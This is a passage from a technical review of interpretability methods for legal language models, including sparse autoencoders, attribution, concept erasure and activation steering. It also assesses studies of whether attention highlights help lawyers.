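A probe can draw on thousands of numbers at once, so it is hard to tell what it responds to. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into pieces that are easier to inspect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives the usual form, where *h* is the activation vector:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

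The first step turns *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *a*, most of which are zero. The second step rebuilds *h* from the few active features. Training adjusts both steps to keep the rebuilt vector close to the original. The autoencoders that Zhang and Ashley used for Qwen3-8B have 65,536 features per layer, of which 100 are active for each token.

For each factor, Zhang and Ashley picked the features that best separated the training passages, then tested classifiers that used only those features. The table gives the average AUC over the 26 factors at the middle depth.

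| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| The best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| The best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

At each factor's best depth, the AUC for a single feature ranged from 0.86 to 1.00. A few features out of tens of thousands therefore carry most of the information the probes detected.

Features that detect legal factors well don't necessarily correspond to legal concepts. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best detector of two factors: that someone could have learned the secret by reverse engineering, and that the defendant actually did. A feature that responds to any mention of reverse engineering could score well on both. When the target is actual reverse engineering, passages about possible reverse engineering make up only about 4% of the negative examples, so a feature that couldn't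 tell the two apart would lose about 0.02 of AUC.

Detecting a feature also doesn't show that the model uses it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* distinguishes features that track the input from features that affect the output. Zhang and Ashley leave suppressing or amplifying features to future work, so they haven't shown whether the models' answers depend on any of these features.

### Input attribution

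Attribution methods start from the output and estimate how much each part of the input contributed to it. Integrated gradients, a popular method, moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline to the real text and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

Here *x* is the input, *x′* is the baseline and *F* is the model's output. If the output is the square of a single input, and that input goes from 0 to 3, the gradient rises steadily from 0 to 6. Its average is 3, so the attribution is 3 × 3 = 9, which equals the change in the output. Using only the gradient at the end point would give 6 × 3 = 18.

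Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, applied this method to LEGAL-BERT, a small model trained on legal text. They fine-tuned it on European Court of Human Rights cases to predict, from the facts of a case, which articles the applicant claimed had been violated and which of those claims the court upheld. The model did well on successful claims (an F1 score of 0.78) but badly on rejected ones (0.17).

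They then compared each paragraph's attribution with whether the court had referred to that paragraph in its ruling. The correlations were between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value, for both integrated gradients and a second method that estimates what made the model choose one outcome over another. Random scores gave correlations of up to 0.045. In a custody case, the model correctly predicted that the father had received a fair trial. The paragraph that the second method ranked highest supports that outcome, since it says a court dismissed his request for not submitting the required documents. The next paragraph describes the mother's refusal to cooperate, which if anything supports his complaint.

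Such low correlations are a bad sign for anyone who wants to show these attributions to a lawyer, but they are weaker evidence about the model. This is because courts refer to some facts only as background, and a model could rely on relevant facts that the court didn't cite. The attribution method could also be wrong about what the model relied on.

Attributions are also hard to compare across models that split text differently. Belew used integrated gradients to compare BERT with three legal models and traced most of the difference between them to their tokenizers. The results on one task, deciding whether a sentence overrules earlier law, fit his conclusion. BERT and the legal model that shares its tokenizer had average attribution totals of 0.54 and 0.62, while the two models with their own vocabularies had 1.84 and 1.63.

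The accuracy figures suggest otherwise. In CaseHOLD, a harder task, a model has to choose which of five legal holdings belongs with a citation:

| Model | Vocabulary | Training text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | general | general | 0.620 |
| BERT trained further on case law | general | general, then US case law | 0.681 |
| BERT design trained only on case law | legal | US case law | 0.687 |
| LEGAL-BERT | legal | legislation, cases and contracts | 0.661 |

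Further training on case law, without changing the tokenizer, raised F1 by 0.061, about nine-tenths of the gap between BERT and the best legal model. Tokenizers therefore explain little of the difference in accuracy on this task, though they may explain much of the difference in attributions.

Belew describes the general model as BERT with a further million training steps on Wikipedia, to match the million steps on case law. The comparison between Mistral 7B and SaulLM-7B lacks this kind of non-legal control. Belew's link leads to ordinary BERT, so it is unclear which version he ran. However, the group that released the legal models reported nearly the same gap, 0.623 against 0.680. This is fairly good evidence that the legal text itself helped BERT, but it doesn't show which legal concepts, if any, the model learned.

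### Concept erasure

Concept erasure removes from the activations whatever a simple classifier could use to detect a concept, then measures how much worse the model performs. In the simplest case, the concept lies along one direction *u*, a vector of length 1, and erasure subtracts that component:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\, u$$

If the model performs as well with *h′* as with *h*, it apparently didn't need that direction. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used a method that finds the direction by training a classifier to detect the concept while optimizing the erasure to prevent the classifier from detecting it.

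Researchers erased seven types of legal argument and 20 concepts related to fair trials, such as the presumption of innocence, from LEGAL-BERT's last layer. The F1 score for predicting outcomes fell by at most 0.26, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

The scores of 0.39 and 0.13 on rejected claims probably come from different cases, so the apparently large fall of 0.26 is probably not real. The published results include only one score without erasure, and it closely matches the scores for the fair-trial cases, not those for the cases with labelled arguments. Within the fair-trial cases, the largest fall on the test set was 0.16, on successful claims, after erasing the right to examine witnesses.

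The experiment is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use legal concepts. For 11 of the 20 fair-trial concepts, the classifier had an F1 score of 0 on the test cases before any erasure, meaning that it didn't correctly identify any case with the concept. Erasing those concepts therefore tests very little. The test sets were also small, with reported accuracies consistent with 22 cases for the arguments and 32 for the fair-trial concepts.

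The result of erasing a concept also depends on the layer, because by the last layer the model may already have used the concept to work out the outcome. Suppose a middle layer represents the fact that the defendant couldn't question a witness, and a later layer turns this into evidence of a violation. Erasing the fact at the last layer can leave that evidence in place, so the prediction stays the same even though it depended on the concept.

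### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhang and Ashley could detect every concept they looked for, while Staliūnaitė and colleagues often couldn't detect theirs and found that removing them made little difference. The studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Zhang and Ashley | Staliūnaitė and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | three general text generators, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | LEGAL-BERT, about 110 million parameters, fine-tuned to predict outcomes |
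| Text | generated passages of two to four sentences | facts of real cases |
| Labels | fact patterns stated in the passage | arguments and legal concepts that annotators identified in the case |
| Labelled data | 217 to 324 passages per factor | 373 and 735 cases in total |
| Test | can a classifier detect the concept? | does the predicted outcome get worse without it? |

The labels may matter most. A passage written to express a factor almost has to contain words that identify it. But the facts of a human rights case may contain little sign of which type of argument the court later made, so there may have been nothing for LEGAL-BERT to encode.

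Even with the same model and text, a probe might detect a concept that the model doesn't use. The probe learns its own weights, so it can pick out a direction in the activations that the model's later layers ignore. Training can also change what those layers do with information already in the activations. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study in which models judged whether a human or an AI had written a text, concludes that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.

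### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether an output depends on encoded information by changing that information and checking whether the output changes too. In the closest legal example, *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. In one version of each case the facts establish the charge, and in the other a decisive condition is different. For example, the defendant acted in self-defence or was too young to be criminally responsible. Language models often predicted that the charge was established in both versions.

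The researchers took pairs that Qwen3-8B had judged correctly, subtracted the activations for the guilty version from those for the other version, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then added this direction to the activations for new cases that the model had wrongly judged guilty. This reduced the model's preference for a guilty verdict, most clearly around layer 22. Subtracting the direction generally had the opposite effect, and random directions of the same length had smaller and less stable effects.

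Directions fitted to each case could reverse between 71% and 83% of the wrong verdicts, but they also weakened the model's correct guilty verdicts in the matching cases. The directions therefore weren't specific to the decisive fact, and some of their effect may have been a general push towards "not established".

An intervention can also act on the answer's format instead of its meaning. If "not established" is always option B, a direction might only raise the probability of B. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) proposes keeping the intervention fixed while changing the layout of the answer options. If the effect follows an option's letter or position rather than its meaning, the intervention hasn't changed a concept.

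Removing information and adding it can give different results. Diera and Scherp chose the sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B that best indicated a given relation between two words. Adding the features for "more general" to unrelated word pairs switched a net 69% of them to that relation. Removing the same features from genuine examples changed the result in only 35% of cases. They suggest that the model encodes this relation redundantly, so other features still indicate it after the removal. They measured these effects on a probe, not on the model's own output. Still, if erasing a concept has no effect, the model may likewise have a second copy of the information.

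### A paired test for "notice of retrenchment"

All three measurements (share, probe and intervention) can use the same passages. Each prompt would begin with the provision from Ho's study, section 25N(7) of the Industrial Disputes Act, under which an unauthorised retrenchment is illegal from the date the worker got notice. The rest of the prompt would be a statement that the employer never applied for permission, one of the four versions below, and a question about the date from which the retrenchment was illegal.

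| Version | Facts | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | On 3 March the manager gave the notice of retrenchment to the worker, and on 8 March to the lawyer. | 3 March |
| B | On 3 March the manager gave the notice of retrenchment to the lawyer, and on 8 March to the worker. | 8 March |
| C | On 8 March the manager gave the notice of retrenchment to the worker, and on 3 March to the lawyer. | 8 March |
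| D | On 8 March the manager gave the notice of retrenchment to the lawyer, and on 3 March to the worker. | 3 March |

A and C contain the same words and the same pairs of neighbouring words but have different answers, and so do B and D. A classifier like the one that nearly matched Zhang and Ashley's probes can therefore do no better than chance. Simple rules also fail, because picking the first date in the text and picking the earlier date each give the right answer in only two of the four versions.

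A model can still answer correctly by using a crude rule, giving whichever date goes with the worker. A second group of passages, also in four versions, prevents this by changing the document instead of the recipient. The manager gives the worker the notice of retrenchment on one date and the holiday rota on the other. To answer correctly in both groups, a model has to connect the right document, the right person and the date.

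Any change to a prompt can shift a model's answer somewhat, even if the meaning stays the same. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends measuring this effect with paraphrases that change a similar proportion of the tokens. In its analysis of one medical dataset, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant against such a baseline. Here, D serves as the baseline because it changes four words of A but should leave the answer the same, whereas B changes only two words and reverses the correct answer. If a model responds to the legal fact, its probabilities should change much more between A and B than between A and D.

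**Attention share.** A and B are identical until the recipient's name, so the causal mask makes their activations at "notice of retrenchment" identical. The two versions can differ only in how later tokens attend to the phrase. The share should cover the tokens of the question and the answer. It may well be the same in all four versions, since the notice is equally relevant in each, so equal shares would not count against the model. The informative comparison is with the share for the holiday rota, or for another document whose name has the same number of tokens.

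The probe learns to detect whether the worker received the notice on 3 March or 8 March. It should use activations from the end of the facts, before the question. Just before the answer, the activations already favour one of the dates, so the probe might detect the coming answer instead of the fact behind it. If the last token of the facts gives a poor result, averaging the activations over all the tokens in the facts is worth trying, because the model may store the date at the token "worker".

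Comparing the overall similarity of the activations would not be enough. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits to Quebec statutes that reversed their legal effect, for example by changing "must" to "may". The edits moved seven similarity measures based on language models by only 2% to 4% of their usual range. Diera and Scherp likewise found that similarity scores barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms, although probes could tell them apart.

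**Intervention.** Following Wang and colleagues, the researcher averages the difference in activations between passages whose right answer is 3 March and passages whose right answer is 8 March. The researcher then adds this average, called the direction, to the model's activations on new passages whose right answer is 8 March. The model's score for "3" minus its score for "8" should rise when the researcher adds the direction, fall when the researcher subtracts it, and hardly change for random directions of the same length. Next, the researcher asks whether the worker got the notice before or after 5 March. If the direction only makes the token "3" more likely, it won't change this answer from "after" to "before". To check for side effects, the researcher also asks for the date of the rota, because the model's answer to that question should stay the same.

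A model could pass the tests described so far by understanding ordinary English. Another group of passages tests the legal content of "retrenchment" by describing how a job ended without using the word. In one version the employer ends the job because orders have fallen, and in the other as a punishment for theft, which is not retrenchment. The question is whether section 25N(7) applies. These passages have no marked phrase, so they work only with the probe and the intervention. A lawyer also needs to review them. In Wang and colleagues' study, legal reviewers rejected 1,086 of the 12,564 pairs that had passed automatic checks.

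The models must not be trained on passages like these before the test, because they may learn how the passages were made. This probably happened when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on their pairs. Both models had F1 scores of about 0.99 on new pairs of the same kind, but their accuracy was about 50% on passages from other sources, which varied in how much evidence supported the charge. When the evidence was insufficient, the models still classified the charge as established in at least 94% of cases.

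### Matching results to claims

The same measurements on Mistral 7B, SaulLM-7B-Base and a control model with similar non-legal training would address all four claims about a learned concept:

| Claim | Attention share | Probe | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model attends to the concept's tokens | higher for the notice than for the matched document, on passages not used to choose the heads | not needed | not needed |
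| The model encodes the concept | not needed | well above chance on new wording and above the control task, with word counts at chance | not needed |
| The output depends on the concept | not needed | not needed | correct answers in every version, and answers that follow the added direction in both formats, with little effect from random directions |
| Legal training taught the concept | not needed | succeeds in SaulLM-7B-Base but fails in Mistral 7B and the control model, including on passages without the word "retrenchment" | same pattern across the three models |

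Only the first claim requires the attention share. If the share were flat but the probe and intervention succeeded, that would mean the model uses the concept without attending to its words more than to other words. If the share were high but the probe failed, that would suggest the heads respond to the phrase regardless of the facts, although the probe might have been applied in the wrong place.

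The claim about training is likely to get mixed results. If the probe succeeds in both Mistral 7B and SaulLM-7B-Base but only the legal model answers correctly, legal training would seem to have improved the use of information the model already encoded. *Represented but misread* copied internal states from one version of a model into another, and doing the same would help here. If SaulLM-7B-Base still reaches the right date when Mistral 7B's activations replace those in its middle layers, Mistral 7B had already encoded the information needed for the answer. If it gets the date wrong, the result is ambiguous, because training may have changed the form in which the later layers can use the information.

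## Attention highlights shown to legal readers

Some legal software predicts which statute applies, or summarises a complaint, and highlights the text that received the most attention from the model as the reason for its output. *Explainable NLLP*, by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, reviewed 40 papers on explaining legal language software and found that attention weights were the main way to take an explanation directly from a model.

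Lawyers may like highlights that don't help them make decisions, and even useful highlights may mark text that the prediction didn't depend on. A study of whether lawyers like the highlights, whether the highlights help them, or whether the prediction depended on the marked text therefore doesn't answer the other two questions.

### How a sentence gets highlighted

Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, built a model that predicts from the facts of a case which statutes apply. One version chooses among 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code, and another among ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. For each statute, the model takes these steps:

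1. Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into a single vector, converts each sentence of the case and the text of the statute into vectors of 768 numbers.
2. An attention head turns the statute's vector into a query and each sentence's vector into a key, both with 100 numbers.
3. The head computes attention weights from the query and keys as a language model does, but with one weight for each sentence instead of each token.
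4. The head uses these weights to average the sentence vectors.
5. Two more heads do the same with their own queries and keys. A small classifier takes all three averages and decides whether the statute applies.
6. If it does, the system displays the sentence with the highest weight in each head.

The user sees one to three sentences, because different heads may select the same sentence. In one case, the model predicted the section on cruelty by a husband or his relatives, and the displayed sentence described a woman's complaint of beatings over dowry.

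Imagine a similar model for labour law, with a single head and a case of three sentences:

| Sentence | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The employer gave the worker a notice of retrenchment. | 2 | 0.665 |
| The employer had not asked for permission. | 1 | 0.245 |
| The worker had joined the firm in 2009. | 0 | 0.090 |

The system would display only the first sentence. A lawyer would also need the second, because the lack of permission makes the retrenchment illegal. The display also leaves out the attention weights. The Indian test cases average 57 sentences, so the top-ranked sentence could have a weight of only 0.05, with the other 95% of the attention spread over the rest of the case.

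Attention in this model is much closer to the output than in Mistral 7B. Only three heads contribute to each prediction, and their averages go straight to the classifier. Sentence-BERT also processes each sentence separately, so a sentence's vector contains nothing from the rest of the case. This avoids the mixing that Jain and Wallace blamed for their weak correlations. Mistral 7B mixes information in every layer, so a highlight from one of its many heads, or from an average of them, would be much weaker evidence of what an answer depended on. Even in the simpler model, a high weight doesn't show whether a sentence counted for or against the statute.

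Researchers have nevertheless looked for legal concepts in the attention of larger models. Tagarelli and Simeri (2021), in *Unsupervised Law Article Mining based on Deep Pre-Trained Language Representation Models*, trained an Italian version of BERT to find the article of the Italian Civil Code that matches a query. They then used BertViz to inspect sentences from the book on inheritance. In an article stating that succession opens at the moment of death, "succession" attended to the words for "opens", "death" and "deceased person". In another article, it attended to "spouse", "donation" and "co-heirs". They took these patterns as a sign that the model can find meaningful connections, and reported that the patterns persisted across other sentences.

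As with Ho's maps, grammar and topic could explain these connections. "Succession" is the subject of "opens", and most of the other content words in an article on inheritance will concern death or family. Each published example shows one or two of the model's 144 attention heads. Tagarelli and Simeri didn't compare these patterns with those of the Italian model before legal training, or test whether the predicted article depended on them.

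### Are the highlights faithful?

Pawar and colleagues tested their highlights by deleting the highlighted sentences from the cases and checking whether the model still predicted the statute. They then ran the model on the highlighted sentences alone.

| Cases | Predictions | Prediction lost without the highlighted sentences | Prediction kept with only those sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 59,087 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
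| European | 1,657 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

The highlighted sentences were usually enough for the prediction but often not necessary. In the European cases, the model predicted the same article 88% of the time without them. Pawar and colleagues suggest that these cases are long and repetitive, so other sentences can support the same prediction. That wouldn't make the highlights wrong, but a lawyer who shows that a highlighted allegation is false can't assume that the prediction would change.

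The figures in the last column are hard to interpret because Pawar and colleagues didn't repeat the test with randomly chosen sentences as a baseline. If the model predicts a common article for almost any short text about a human rights complaint, random sentences would score well too.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, included a random baseline. They trained LEGAL-BERT to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used several methods to select text from each case. One method, MaRC, searches for a short selection that preserves the prediction when the rest of the text is hidden. The first two rows of the table measure the model's confidence in its prediction, scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The other two rows give the model's F1 score, which was 0.77 on the full text.

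| Test | Random | Attention | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence kept with only the selected text (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Confidence lost without the selected text (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| F1 with only the selected text (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| F1 without the selected text (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Attention did no better than chance on the confidence tests but clearly beat it on F1. It also came first in a test that deleted the top-scoring words and retrained the model. A developer could call the same highlights faithful or no better than chance, depending on the test. The methods selected different amounts of text, which can affect the scores.

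Namazov and colleagues then gave a legal expert the selections for ten cases in which the court had found a violation. In seven of the ten, the expert judged that MaRC's selections neither supported a violation nor were enough to establish one. The expert judged the same in nine cases for a method that chooses among several scoring techniques, including attention. Many selections were fragments such as "stated that, based". The study was small, but it shows that text can score well on faithfulness and still fail to persuade a lawyer.

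A highlight can be a good explanation even if it is unpersuasive. If a model relied on paragraph numbers and stray dates, a faithful highlight should mark them, and the lawyer would be right to distrust the prediction. A system that displays only complete, sensible-looking sentences could hide that reliance.

### Do readers like them?

The most favourable evidence comes from a pilot study that Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) ran at Thomson Reuters and reported in *Towards Explainable AI*. It had only two participants, both editors trained as lawyers, whose work included checking machine-written summaries of the allegations in court complaints.

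For each word it writes, the summarising model computes attention weights over the complaint. The researchers averaged these weights over the whole summary, smoothed them across five-word windows, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 within each document. The editors saw the results as shades of blue. For comparison, the researchers also made highlights without using attention, by marking the sentences whose wording overlapped most with the summary.

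In the first round, each editor reviewed 11 cases with attention highlights and 11 without. Three weeks later, they did the same with overlap highlights and new cases. The table gives the median seconds per case.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, first editor | 73.3 | 131.7 |
| Attention, second editor | 83.5 | 170.7 |
| Attention, both | 82.9 | 148.0 |
| Overlap, first editor | 117.0 | 72.2 |
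| Overlap, second editor | 129.5 | 128.0 |
| Overlap, both | 117.9 | 119.5 |

Attention highlights cut the time per case by a median of 37%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0018). Overlap highlights saved almost no time. But the test compared 22 cases, so it is evidence only about how these two editors work. The times also varied for reasons unrelated to highlights. The first editor was as fast without highlights in the second round as with attention highlights in the first round. Since the two kinds of highlight appeared with different cases, the study can't establish how much more time one saves than the other.

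Both editors strongly preferred the attention highlights. They agreed that they trusted the summaries shown with attention highlights, and were neutral about those shown with overlap highlights. The paler passages sometimes contained details worth adding to the summary. In one case, the summary wrongly described an insurance dispute as a car accident, and the highlights helped an editor correct it.

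Some readers trusted the system for weaker reasons. One commented that it "did look at whole case", but the model processed only the first 4,800 words of a complaint, and complaints could run to 100 pages. An editor who saw no injuries highlighted felt confident that there were none, because "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue". But the display could look the same if the model had overlooked an injury. The highlights can also mislead because the rescaling gives every document some text in the darkest blue, even if the model spread its attention almost evenly.

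Norkute and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the edited summaries, and faster review is an improvement only if reviewers still catch the model's errors. In an earlier blind test, editors judged about 75% of the model's summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of editor-written summaries.

### Do readers decide better?

Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, highlighted case text using the weights of an attention network that could predict case outcomes. In an evaluation with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of decisions.

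This result counts against any claim that highlights from a working model will obviously help, but it doesn't prove that highlights have no effect. A comparison of two groups of about 30 people has an 80% chance of detecting a large difference of 0.7 standard deviations, and could easily miss a smaller benefit.

Branting and colleagues also developed an alternative that uses legal labels. In disputes over internet domain names, for example, annotators mark findings in a sample of past decisions, such as that the complainant owns the trademark. Software then finds similar text in other cases. Readers can check the legal reason given by a label, which they would have to work out for themselves from a highlight.

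Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) ran a larger study of how people read, *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*. They randomly assigned 206 students from nine US law schools to read three complaints with or without attention highlights, which came from the same summarising model that the two editors had used. All the students also received a machine-written summary and had to answer questions about each complaint. The software recorded which lines were on the screen every second.

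The highlights had no detectable effect on how students divided their reading time among the parts of a document. The cumulative share of reading time up to any given point in a complaint differed between the two groups by at most about 4 percentage points. Students also did not spend much more time on the most strongly highlighted passages.

In the second complaint, about company fraud, students who saw highlights seemed to read at a steadier pace. The reported p-value was below 0.0001, but the test statistic is far too large for 206 independent observations. The test must have counted thousands of screen positions, many from the same student, so the result is less certain than it looks. The researchers ran this test on only one of the three complaints because the reading patterns for the other two didn't fit a straight line. They present the change as a possibility for further study.

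Nielsen and colleagues find the main result somewhat reassuring because the students didn't appear to defer to the machine. But editors had already approved all three summaries, so the experiment couldn't show whether highlights help readers notice a bad summary or make them more likely to accept it. It also compared proportions of time, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the editors' gain in speed.

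### How to judge such a system

Newer studies have mostly examined other forms of help. In *Vichara* (2026), legal experts rated four language models' written explanations of predicted outcomes in Indian appeals, 25 per model. The experts preferred GPT-4o-mini's explanations, while Qwen2.5-7B's scored best on automatic measures. Expert ratings better indicate whether an explanation convinces lawyers, but a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction could do harm.

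*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on decision aids for judges, found that risk scores had very modest effects at most. A field experiment with a sample of 1,891 found none. The review also found no evidence that judges relied too much on the scores. These results are a reason to doubt that adding information to a judge's screen will change decisions much, although risk scores are not the same as highlights.

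In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) argue that highlighting a possible error still leaves the reader to find the correction. Their prototype marks claims that the witness's testimony doesn't support and lists facts missing from the summary. They haven't reported a test with users. They say the Thomson Reuters pilot demonstrated greater trust and faster editing among legal experts, but they don't mention that it had two participants or that overlap highlights saved no time.

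A law firm or court considering a system with highlights should therefore run its own test that includes wrong predictions. Only 45% of the Indian penal sections that Pawar and colleagues' model predicted were correct. The researchers expect users to discard a prediction if its explanation makes no sense, so the test should measure how often lawyers reject wrong predictions and how often they accept correct ones.

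Some lawyers should see the real highlights, some should see none, and some should see highlights on randomly chosen sentences. If random highlights raise confidence as much as real ones, the increase doesn't come from information in the model's attention. *JudgmentLens* (2026), which tested a reading tool for court judgments on 16 people without legal training, is another useful precedent because it scored their comprehension separately from how well they felt they understood the decision.

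Such a trial needs many more people than most of these studies had. Suppose lawyers accept 40% of wrong predictions without highlights and 30% with them. If each lawyer judged one wrong prediction, the trial would need about 356 lawyers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each lawyer judge several cases would reduce that number, provided the analysis doesn't treat one lawyer's answers as independent of each other.

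The developer can test faithfulness without lawyers. They can delete the highlighted sentences from one copy of each case, delete the same number of random sentences of similar length from another copy, and report how often the prediction changes after each kind of deletion.
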